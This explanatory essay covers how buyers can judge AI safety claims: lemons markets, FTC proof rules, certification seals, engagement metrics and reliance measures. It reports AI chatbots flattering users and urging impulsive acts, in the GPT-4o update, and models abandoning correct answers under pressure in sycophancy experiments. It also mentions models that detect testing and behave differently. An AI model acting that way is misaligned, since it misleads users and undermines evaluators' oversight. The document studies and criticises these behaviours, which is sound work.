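No company can test every question people might ask, and few users would read hundreds of separate scores, but a company can test the uses it chooses to advertise. If it promotes a chatbot for health questions, it can test the chatbot on questions like the ones its customers ask and publish how often the answers are wrong.

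## The case for independent proof before a safety claim

Buyers can match their trust to a product's reliability only if someone has measured that reliability, and for most AI products only the seller has. Supporters of independent proof argue that buyers learn nothing from a safety claim until somebody with no stake in the sale has tested it. A careful company and a careless one can both print "safe for teenagers" on a website, so a parent can't use the phrase to tell them apart.

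Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derives a condition for website seals that applies equally well to advertisements. A claim should raise a buyer's estimate of safety only if

P(claim | safe) > P(claim | unsafe),

meaning that safe products carry the claim more often than unsafe ones do. Suppose 60% of the chatbots sold to schools are safe. If nine in ten sellers of each kind advertise safety, a school that sees the claim should still put the chance at 60%. If only three in ten of the unsafe sellers dared to make the claim, the school could raise its estimate to 82%. Independent testing is one way to stop unsafe sellers from making the claim, and fear of exposure is another. An unverified claim is therefore worthless only where lying is cheap.

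### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed how much damage this can do. His main example is used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). To illustrate his model with round numbers, suppose that cars are worth anywhere from $0 to $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and that any buyer would value the same car at 50% more. Every car should then change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all the cars sell at one price.

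At $20,000 every owner would sell. The average car would then be worth $15,000 to a buyer, so nobody would pay $20,000. At $15,000 the owners of the best quarter of the cars would keep them, and the average car still for sale would be worth only $11,250 to a buyer. At any price p, the average car for sale is worth p/2 to its owner and therefore 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price, so no cars sell.

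Markets for AI safety products are more likely to lose only their better sellers than to lose every seller. Suppose schools want software that alerts staff when a pupil tells a chatbot about self-harm. A well-tested version costs $60 per pupil to supply and is worth $80 to the school, while an untested version costs $20 and is worth $30. If half the versions on sale are well tested and schools can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $55. Careful firms would lose $5 per pupil at that price, so they leave, and schools can then buy only untested software. If at least 60% of the versions were well tested, the average value would cover the careful firms' costs and they could stay. Akerlof counts this lost honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

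People who buy safety learn what they have bought much more slowly than car owners, who find out by driving. If a product fails once in 1,000 uses, it still has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 uses without a failure, so a buyer would need roughly that many clean uses to be 95% sure that the failure rate was lower. For a self-harm alert, the uses that count are conversations with pupils in real distress, and few schools will ever see 3,000 of those. The school would also have to notice each failure, which is hard because a missed alert looks the same as a day when no alert was needed. The count would have to start again after a software update.

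This weakens two of the remedies Akerlof lists. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but a refund does little for the family of a pupil whose message set off no alert. A brand name lets disappointed customers punish a firm by buying less from it, but only if they discover that the product failed. He also mentions licences and certificates, which don't depend on the buyer noticing a failure.

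A believable test can reverse the lemons problem. Athenarium's *Cars and lemons* quotes the economist David Autor as saying that with credible disclosure "the good products drive down the price of the bad ones". If a trustworthy test of the alert software cost $5 per pupil, careful firms could pay for it and still sell at up to $80. Schools would soon suspect any firm that refused the test and would offer that firm no more than $30.

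### What US advertisers must already be able to prove

US law requires advertisers to have proof, though the proof need not be independent. Under its substantiation rule, the FTC expects a firm to have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim, stated or implied, before the advertisement runs. In its 1972 *Pfizer* decision, the agency warned that an unsupported claim would break the law even if it was true, as *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* recounts. A firm that finds the evidence afterwards has still broken the rule, although the FTC may then decide the case isn't worth bringing.

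The amount of evidence a firm needs depends on the claim. A firm that advertises that "tests prove" something must have those tests. In other cases, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would think reasonable. Because false safety claims can injure people, the FTC usually requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for them, which means tests or studies that use methods experts accept and that qualified people have evaluated. Money-back guarantees and letters from happy customers do not count.

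The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved this stricter standard in *Firestone Tire Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973). Firestone had advertised that a wide tyre would "stop 25% quicker". In the company's only comparative test, ten runs at 15 miles per hour on wet, smooth concrete, the tyre had stopped in 29.8% less distance than a narrower one. The court accepted that the claim might be true, but it upheld the FTC's order because the FTC had found that a test on one surface could not support a claim about all roads, and that drivers could not check the claim themselves. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot company that tests its filter on one kind of question and advertises it for every kind.

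The court also upheld the FTC's objection to the slogan "The Safe Tire". In Firestone's own survey, 15.3% of tyre buyers took the advertisement to mean that every tyre was free of defects or safe no matter how they used it. The Sixth Circuit was reluctant to overrule the FTC when an advertisement had misled as few as 10% or 15% of buyers.

Protzmann, an attorney at the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, writes in *AI Washing and the Law* that these rules apply in full to AI. She notes that Microsoft had based productivity claims for its Copilot assistant on users' perceptions instead of objective data. The FTC is also paying more attention to AI firms. In July, it proposed a policy statement that treats their marketing as a promise of the most reliable answer possible, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026). In September, the Associated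 Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reported that the agency had confirmed it was investigating several AI companies.

Even so, the rule does little to help a buyer judge a safety claim. The FTC does not approve advertisements in advance, and it generally asks for a firm's evidence in private. A parent who reads a safety claim can't tell whether the firm has many test results or none. The rule works by making false claims riskier, so its effect depends on how often the agency catches them.

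Supporters of independent proof want outsiders to verify a safety claim before a company makes it. That would prevent some false claims but delay some true ones. Waymo, for instance, would have had to wait to publish its crash comparison until outsiders such as IIHS had checked it, and some people might have gone on driving themselves in the meantime. Letting firms make a claim once they had published enough for outsiders to check it, as Waymo has done, would cause less delay.

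### A plan for certifying outcomes

In July 2026 the Digital Trust Council, a group that works on AI certification, published a plan for independent testing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who wrote the plan, argue that safer AI goes unrewarded because of three gaps. One is the lemons problem, in which buyers can't tell responsible firms from imitators.

The second gap is that evaluators usually test a model before release, but safety depends on how the whole product works in use. In a laboratory, a model might recognise every mention of self-harm, but a school using it might send the alerts to an inbox that nobody reads. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that advanced models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The United States also has no general duty to report AI failures after release, as it does for aviation accidents.

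The third gap is that evaluators measure the harm a product avoids but seldom the good it does, so a firm that meets the minimum has little reason to go further. This matters to a parent weighing a chatbot's help with homework against its risks, but less for judging whether a safety claim is true, since such a claim is mostly about harm.

To illustrate the first gap, they cite the survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, few of whom thought they could assess AI risks well. Only 27% said they had enough expertise in responsible AI, whereas ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* (2026) reports that 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance questions in general. According to Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey* (2026), Reframe Venture ran the survey with two partners, and all three organisations promote investment in responsible AI. Reframe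 Venture found respondents through an open call and hoped for 100.

People who answer such a call probably care about the subject more than most investors do, so their faith in the financial prospects of responsible firms may not be typical. But their interest strengthens the finding about expertise, because if even interested investors can't assess AI risks, the rest are unlikely to do better.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that candour alone won't close the gap, because a risk that a firm has documented but not fixed can hurt it more than one it never acknowledged. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, Brinsa (2026) raises a similar concern about the FTC's investigation, in which incident logs and system cards (public reports on a model's tests and limits) could become evidence against the firms that wrote them. A certifier could read such records in confidence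 and publish only the result. The firm would still run some risk, because a court could order it to hand over the records.

The plan calls for an institution with no conflict of interest to issue certificates that let buyers compare how products perform in actual use. Products would earn higher tiers with stronger evidence, and the lowest tier would use evidence that many firms already collect. One model is LEED, a rating system for green buildings that lets a building reach a tier without doing well on everything. That would be dangerous for safety products if good marks for accessibility could make up for missed self-harm alerts. The plan also calls for a minimum standard for risk, but it would have to cover each advertised protection separately.

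They admit that certification will change little if buyers choose on price and convenience, so they propose building it into purchasing rules, insurance and investors' checks. SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customer data, spread this way after corporate buyers began to demand it, though no law required it. Governments may help too. In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations will check AI systems against goals set by the state.

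The people who wrote the plan have an interest in certification. Catherine Feldman, who co-wrote it, founded the Digital Trust Council, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says she leads a project to develop certifications for trustworthy AI. When she and her co-authors score ten existing standards and schemes and find none sufficient, they are judging possible competitors. Their argument may still be right, but it needs support from people with less to gain, and the best-known study of online seals is evidence against it.

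### A seal that marked the worse sites

In the 2000s many websites, including those of Microsoft and eBay, displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe. Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, tested whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it. He checked which of about half a million of the most visited websites had a TRUSTe seal in January 2006. He also checked for a stricter and much rarer privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network.

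To judge how the sites behaved, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on a virtual computer, scanned for spyware, and checked for scams and excessive pop-ups.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
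| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site slightly less.

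Edelman explains this by adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people it is least meant for. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a famous shop that customers already trust, so dubious sites will seek out a seal that is easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and it reported revoking only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. One company with the seal made advertising software that was disguised as a printer driver and reinstalled itself after users removed it.

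None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by this measure, but by January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 members were. Edelman suggests that the early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit while users were slow to notice. Users had little chance to notice because almost 95% of the certified sites in his main comparison were trustworthy.

The result calls for some caution because Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed, and because the gap depends on which sites he compared. The share of untrustworthy sites was lower among all of TRUSTe's members than among its popular ones. But the result held when he allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

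A more basic objection is that TRUSTe never promised what SiteAdvisor measured. Its rules did not ban bundled adware or limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. If he is right, the seal could correctly show that a site followed TRUSTe's rules and still lead users to trust the site too much, and a narrow AI certificate could have the same effect.

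TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings and called its process rigorous because 12% of applicants failed and all the others had to make changes before they were certified. A failure rate is weak evidence of rigor unless we know who failed. If 40 of every 100 applicants are untrustworthy and the certifier rejects 12, then 28 of the 88 seals, or 32%, will go to untrustworthy sites even if all 12 rejected applicants are untrustworthy.

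### What separates a working seal from a misleading one

The study is strong evidence against lax certification, but it doesn't show that every seal fails. Sites with the BBBOnLine seal did better than average, although with only three bad sites among 287, the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints, so it looked at how a business had behaved as well as what it promised. These checks were slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants, while TRUSTe had well over a thousand members.

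SiteAdvisor shows how to test outcomes on a larger scale. It measured what sites did without waiting for them to apply, so dubious sites could not opt in to its ratings. An independent test still has to resemble real use. Federal-Mogul, a car-parts company, hired an independent tester for its brake pads. But Kelley Drye's *FTC Hits the Brakes on Brake Pad Claims* explains that the company's protocol had drivers press the pedal lightly, which people don't do in an emergency.

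Edelman (2006) also points out that certifiers are unlikely to set strict rules when they earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year, so it lost income whenever it refused a site. Charging for the test regardless of the result would help, but firms could still shop around for a lenient tester. It would be safer if buyers or insurers paid, as insurers do for IIHS, or if a regulator chose the tester. BBBOnLine also charged its members up to $7,000 a year, so fees from applicants don't always make a seal unreliable. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for careless approvals and publishing the complaints they receive, which would give them a reason to be strict even when applicants pay.

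A certifier must also be able and willing to withdraw the seal. A company can update an AI product every few weeks, and a certificate for last spring's version may be weak evidence about the current one. Trust in a seal is warranted only if a product would lose the seal after becoming less reliable. The certifier needs to repeat its tests, see reports of failures, and be able to survive losing a large customer.

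### What current AI certificates show

The best-known AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Auditors check whether the organisation has suitable policies, responsibilities and controls. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared existing schemes and rated the standard "strong" on assurance and on covering a system's whole life, but "none" on real-world impact and on giving buyers a usable signal. They note that a company could meet every requirement and still sell a product that benefits nobody.

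For a chatbot with parental alerts, such a certificate means that the company has a process for managing its AI's risks, but a parent can't learn from it how many crises the alerts miss. Similarly, the FTC agreed that Firestone had used the best testing and quality control known to the industry, but defective tyres could still reach customers.

A good process still helps, because a company that records its failures is more likely to find and fix them. A business choosing a supplier may reasonably ask for both the certificate and test results. But if a firm puts the certificate next to a consumer product and buyers take it to mean that the product is safe, the firm needs evidence for that implied claim, and a management audit doesn't provide it. The FTC has said that approval from a self-regulatory group does not automatically protect an advertiser.

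Some AI badges require much less. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a digital badge to organisations that sign its AI Trustworthy Pledge. Careless firms can sign a pledge as easily as careful ones, so the badge does little to tell them apart. Similarly, TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy, according to Edelman.

Other schemes come closer to testing the product. The IEEE Standards Association, part of a large engineering society, runs CertifAIEd, which assesses AI systems for qualities such as transparency and fairness. It has authorised 167 assessors in 28 countries. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rate CertifAIEd "strong" on measurement and assurance but only "partial" on impact.

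A useful certificate for a single feature can be inexpensive. To check parental alerts, a certifier could open ordinary teenage accounts without telling the company, hold realistic conversations about self-harm and record whether the parent's account received a warning. If each of 59 such conversations produced a warning, the certifier could be 95% confident that the alerts missed fewer than 5% of conversations like those. It could repeat the test after each major update, publish the result and withdraw the certificate if the alerts began to fail. The certificate would cover only the alerts, so the company would need other evidence before it called the whole chatbot safe.

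## What firms measure when they set out to build trust

Companies that sell AI products mostly measure how many people sign up, how many come back, and how often they click a thumbs-up or accept a suggestion. These numbers tend to rise when people trust a product more, whether or not it has become more reliable. A certifier checking parental alerts would instead count the alerts that never arrived. A product can record sign-ups, return visits and clicks automatically, but it can't record a wrong answer unless someone knows the right one.

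### The numbers that stand in for trust

Some firms say openly that they pursue such targets. GitHub, which hosts software projects, sells Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as programmers type. GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that it built the original Copilot for "the highest acceptance rate possible", meaning that programmers would accept as large a share of its suggestions as possible. It later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

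A firm can also raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. Devin's *The Golden Metrics*, a blog post from a competitor, accuses Copilot of benefiting from this. Suppose programmers accept 30 of a tool's 100 suggestions, including five of the 50 hardest. If the tool stops offering those 50, the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%, but programmers get five fewer useful suggestions.

GitHub now also counts "accepted and retained characters", the amount of suggested code that survives later editing. This is a better measure, though programmers will also keep bugs they don't notice. GitHub's newer model raised it by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Before release, the company also checks whether suggested code builds and passes tests, which measures reliability directly.

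In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it says this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings matter even more, because OpenAI has used them to train models and to decide whether to release them.

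*Measuring What Matters* (Nkoom, 2026) advises companies with AI home-search tools to ask users whether the AI seems reliable and whether it seems to act in their interest. It also recommends tracking satisfaction, willingness to recommend the tool, and the share of users who return within 30 days. The guide doesn't establish that product teams follow this advice, so the claim that firms treat survey trust scores as targets is an inference.

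Sign-ups are a similar case. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports how often people use ChatGPT and for how many kinds of task, but a company can publish a number without using it to guide decisions. Although any subscription business wants more customers, treating sign-ups as a sign of trust is an inference.

Many software companies also run "trust centres", web pages that collect security certificates and audit reports for corporate buyers. An obvious purpose is to speed up buyers' checks. Firms may measure the time saved and count it as trust, but this is again an inference.

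Specific features meant to build trust can have better measures. GitHub's secret scanning warns programmers who have left passwords or access keys in their code. *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes an effort to make these alerts easier to trust by cutting false alarms, so trust would rise because the alerts had become more reliable. In another announcement, GitHub reported better detection and an 11.5% rise in what it calls "weighted acceptance". Acceptance is fairly good evidence here, since a programmer can usually tell whether a string of characters is a real password.

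### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

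An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has weight w and the ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins only when

0.8w + 0.5(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w), which is the same as w > 2/3.

Once the ratings carry more than a third of the weight, training favours flattery, even though the primary signal still scores honesty higher. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

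Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. A small group of users seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which some people get the new version and others keep the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried mostly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

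The update had good numbers, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. In a fuller account published on 2 May, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, invite some users to try updates early, and let concerns about the model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

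Those concerns now include hallucination, deception and reliability. Previously, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block releases. A model that users liked could therefore be released even if it misled them, unless it failed some other safety test. The new policy is an improvement if OpenAI keeps to it, because poor reliability could then block a release even if users rated the model highly.

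### Experiments on sycophantic AI

The GPT-4o episode shows that users' approval can mislead a firm, but not how much flattery affects trust. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured this in three experiments with 2,405 people. They first tested 11 AI models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the user in 51% of disputes from a Reddit forum where members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

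In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real dispute from their own lives. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in each experiment. Trust in ability is scored from 0 to 7, and the other answers from 1 to 7.

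| Experiment | People | Trust in the adviser's ability | Likely to use it again | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +0.47 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +0.68 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +0.43 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

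The effect on trust was modest, about 8% in the live chat, but the effect on judgement was larger. Participants in the live chat felt 25% more in the right after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those given non-sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice.

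The experiments with imagined disputes are close to Jacovi and Miller's test, in which warranted trust should fall when a product gets worse. The sycophantic replies were wrong by the forum's standard, yet people trusted the sycophantic adviser more. A firm that tried to raise either trust or repeat use would have chosen the worse adviser.

The second experiment also found that trust scores are a poor guide to influence. People rated the same reply as less trustworthy when they believed an AI had written it, but the label made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their judgement. A firm that sees a low trust score may therefore wrongly assume that its users are on their guard.

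The comparison had no neutral adviser, an important weakness that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. In the live chat described in their preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one version of GPT-4o had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other had to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap in trust may come from people's dislike of a chatbot that condemned them. Nobody outside the live disputes knew who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The evidence of harm to judgement is stronger for the imagined disputes.

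In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared trust with accuracy more directly. They tested GPT-5.4-mini unmodified and with instructions that made it objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on a test of general knowledge. A simulated user then argued repeatedly for wrong answers to a different set of questions. By the end, the objective version was still right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

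They also had 200 people each discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one of the four versions. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.73 for the objective version and 4.26 for the unmodified one. Trust in the strongly sycophantic version did not differ significantly from trust in the unmodified one, although it gave in to pressure far more often. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference.

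A firm that used these ratings to choose between versions would have rejected the one that best resisted pressure. The results don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and trust in separate tasks, and the objective version may have seemed cold as well as independent. The unmodified version agreed with users' stated opinions between 72% and 80% of the time on three sets of questions where a neutral model would score 50%, so sycophancy persisted after GPT-4o.

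### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, is a better measure than trust scores or acceptance rates. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it and found that researchers still disagree about the details. They warn that people can score well on agreement with a very accurate system by accepting all its advice without judging it.

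Suppose a company tests two designs of a product that makes 200 recommendations, 160 of them right. Design A presents each recommendation confidently with a large "accept" button, while design B shows the evidence behind it. Assume that a user who rejects a wrong recommendation reaches the right answer, and a user who rejects a right one reaches a wrong answer.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
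| Right recommendations followed (out of 160) | 152 | 144 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (out of 40) | 36 | 12 |
| Acceptance rate | 94% | 78% |
| Correct final decisions | 78% | 86% |

A company with an acceptance target would choose design A, although its users make 16 more mistakes. They would do slightly better by accepting all the advice without looking, which would make them right 80% of the time. They reject so little of the wrong advice that their few rejections cause more mistakes than they prevent.

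The conflict comes from the way the two numbers work. Let r be the share of recommendations that are right, a the share of right ones that users follow, and b the share of wrong ones that they reject. Then

correct decisions = ra + (1 − r)b

acceptance rate = ra + (1 − r)(1 − b).

If users get better at rejecting wrong advice, b rises, and correct decisions go up by the same amount that acceptance goes down. A firm that rewards its designers for acceptance therefore penalises them whenever they help users catch a mistake.

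Real users who reject wrong advice won't always find the right answer. Design B's users follow eight fewer right recommendations than design A's but reject 24 more wrong ones, so design B remains better as long as more than a third of those who reject wrong advice then find the right answer. Design A would be better if users had no way of finding the right answer themselves.

Acceptance can also rise because the company improves its product. If 90% of the recommendations were right, and design B's users were as discerning as before, acceptance would rise from 78% to 84%. The company therefore can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether its product has improved or its users have become less careful.

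To separate these explanations, researchers usually ask people to answer a question alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out two measures that a group led by Schemmer developed for this method:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that received right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that received wrong advice.

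Suppose an insurance assessor gets 40 claims wrong at first and then receives correct advice from an AI on all of them. If she corrects 30, her relative AI reliance is 75%. On another 20 claims, her first answer is right but the AI's advice is wrong. If she keeps only eight of those answers, her relative self-reliance is 40%, so she needs help spotting the AI's mistakes more than encouragement to use it.

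*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both measures alongside an "agreement fraction", the share of all final decisions that match the system's advice. Like an acceptance rate, it includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the AI. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also divides the rate at which people adopt right advice by the rate at which they adopt wrong advice. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong would have a ratio of 1. For the invented designs, a similar ratio based on all recommendations would be about 1.06 for design A and 3 for design B.

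Companies have a practical reason to prefer acceptance rates to measures of appropriate reliance. To measure appropriate reliance, they must know the right answer and what the user would have done without advice, and a live product rarely records either. But they could measure it before release by giving a group of users a few hundred cases with known answers, as researchers do.

After release, firms can look for indirect signs. Nkoom suggests comparing how often users accept the AI's recommendations with what they do next. A home-search company, for example, would worry if buyers toured every house the AI recommended but made few offers. Redfin, a US property company, reported that people who used its conversational search were 47% more likely to request a tour. But the guide notes that the keenest buyers may have been the ones who chose to use it. The guide also treats high acceptance by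 users who rarely read the AI's explanations as a warning of overtrust. That sign is less reliable, because people may sensibly stop reading explanations from a tool that is nearly always right.

### Whether customers leave when they trust too much

Firms can reply that these are short-term problems. A customer who relies on bad advice will eventually suffer for it and cancel, so a firm that wants to keep customers for years has a reason to prevent overtrust. OpenAI makes a version of this argument. It says that its goals match its users' because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe "for the long haul", and that less time spent in the product is often a sign that it worked.

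The argument depends on customers noticing mistakes and blaming the product for them. In the invented example, users follow 36 wrong recommendations under design A and 12 under design B. If each one has a 0.5% chance of making a user leave, design A loses about 16.5% of its users by the end and design B loses 5.8%, which gives the company a strong reason to prefer design B. But if people notice only a tenth as many of the mistakes, the losses fall to 1.8% and 0.6%, and design A could easily make up the difference by being slightly more pleasant to use.

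The GPT-4o episode gives the reply some support, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days, partly because of user feedback. But the sycophancy was obvious enough for people to notice over a weekend, and OpenAI did not mention customers leaving in its accounts of the episode. A less sycophantic update might have kept its good ratings for much longer.

A longer experiment provides evidence against the reply. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

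People consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt that it understood them better. That feeling grew over the three weeks, whereas if the reply were right, they should have grown disappointed. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their real social lives slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Because this study had a neutral chatbot, dislike of a hostile one can't explain the difference, though it might in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

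The sycophantic chatbot did not drive people away either. About 84% of those with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence about paying customers, though, because participants were paid to take part and got a bonus for finishing. Three weeks may also be too short for someone to regret ending a friendship.

Another 500 people tried all three types of chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mainly said it understood them best, and were no more likely than people who preferred another chatbot to say theirs gave the most useful advice. Using a chatbot may also make people more likely to return. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose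 an AI over a person for the next such conversation. They chose straight afterwards, so these two experiments can't show whether the preference lasts.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that engagement was never a good measure of social media users' wellbeing, and they expect AI firms to repeat that history. The comparison fits companion chatbots better than software that reads invoices, whose mistakes eventually appear in a company's accounts. Overtrust is therefore most likely to reduce retention when a product's errors cost customers money they can trace, and least likely to when a bad answer feels like good advice.

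A firm could test the reply on its own customers by checking whether those who received more wrong answers cancelled sooner. It would first need to find out which answers were wrong, and it could then target reliability directly.

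## Whether safety claims and features raise trust beyond reliability

Companies often advertise a product's safety just after improving it, so when customers' trust rises, it is hard to tell whether the advertisement or the improvement caused it. Researchers can separate the two by leaving the product alone and changing only its name, label, how confident it sounds or how it explains itself, so that any difference in trust must come from the message.

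People's stated trust can also change while their behaviour stays much the same. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people encountered a sycophantic chatbot with or without a label warning of its sycophancy. The warnings lowered trust in its performance by about a tenth of a standard deviation and made people slightly less likely to want to return, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. A badge that raises trust scores might also leave behaviour unchanged, so experiments that measure behaviour deserve more weight than those that measure only stated trust.

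### Different names for the same system

IIHS tested names on their own in a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five driver-assistance systems, chosen at random (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name*). They told drivers each system's name but not who made it or what it could do. All five systems could steer and control speed at the same time, and all needed an attentive driver.

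IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of drivers who heard Tesla's name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other system names, the figure was 33% or lower. Six percent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

Drivers who knew the systems would probably have answered differently. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers when they took their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. Yet more drivers thought it was safe to let go with Autopilot than with Super Cruise, so the names misled people about which system allowed it. Some drivers may have recognised Autopilot from the news, so their answers may reflect Tesla's reputation as well as the name. The survey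 also measured only beliefs, and few of the drivers had ever used such a system.

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) taught 90 people to use the same system, Super Cruise, under two different names. Half learned to use "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned to use "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what it could do. Both sets of materials gave the same basic safety facts. Each participant then drove a Cadillac with its logos covered for about 31 miles on a Maryland motorway, with a researcher in the passenger seat.

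| | DriveAssist group | AutonoDrive group |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system does not react to cars alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it does not react to cars behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took over five seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% |
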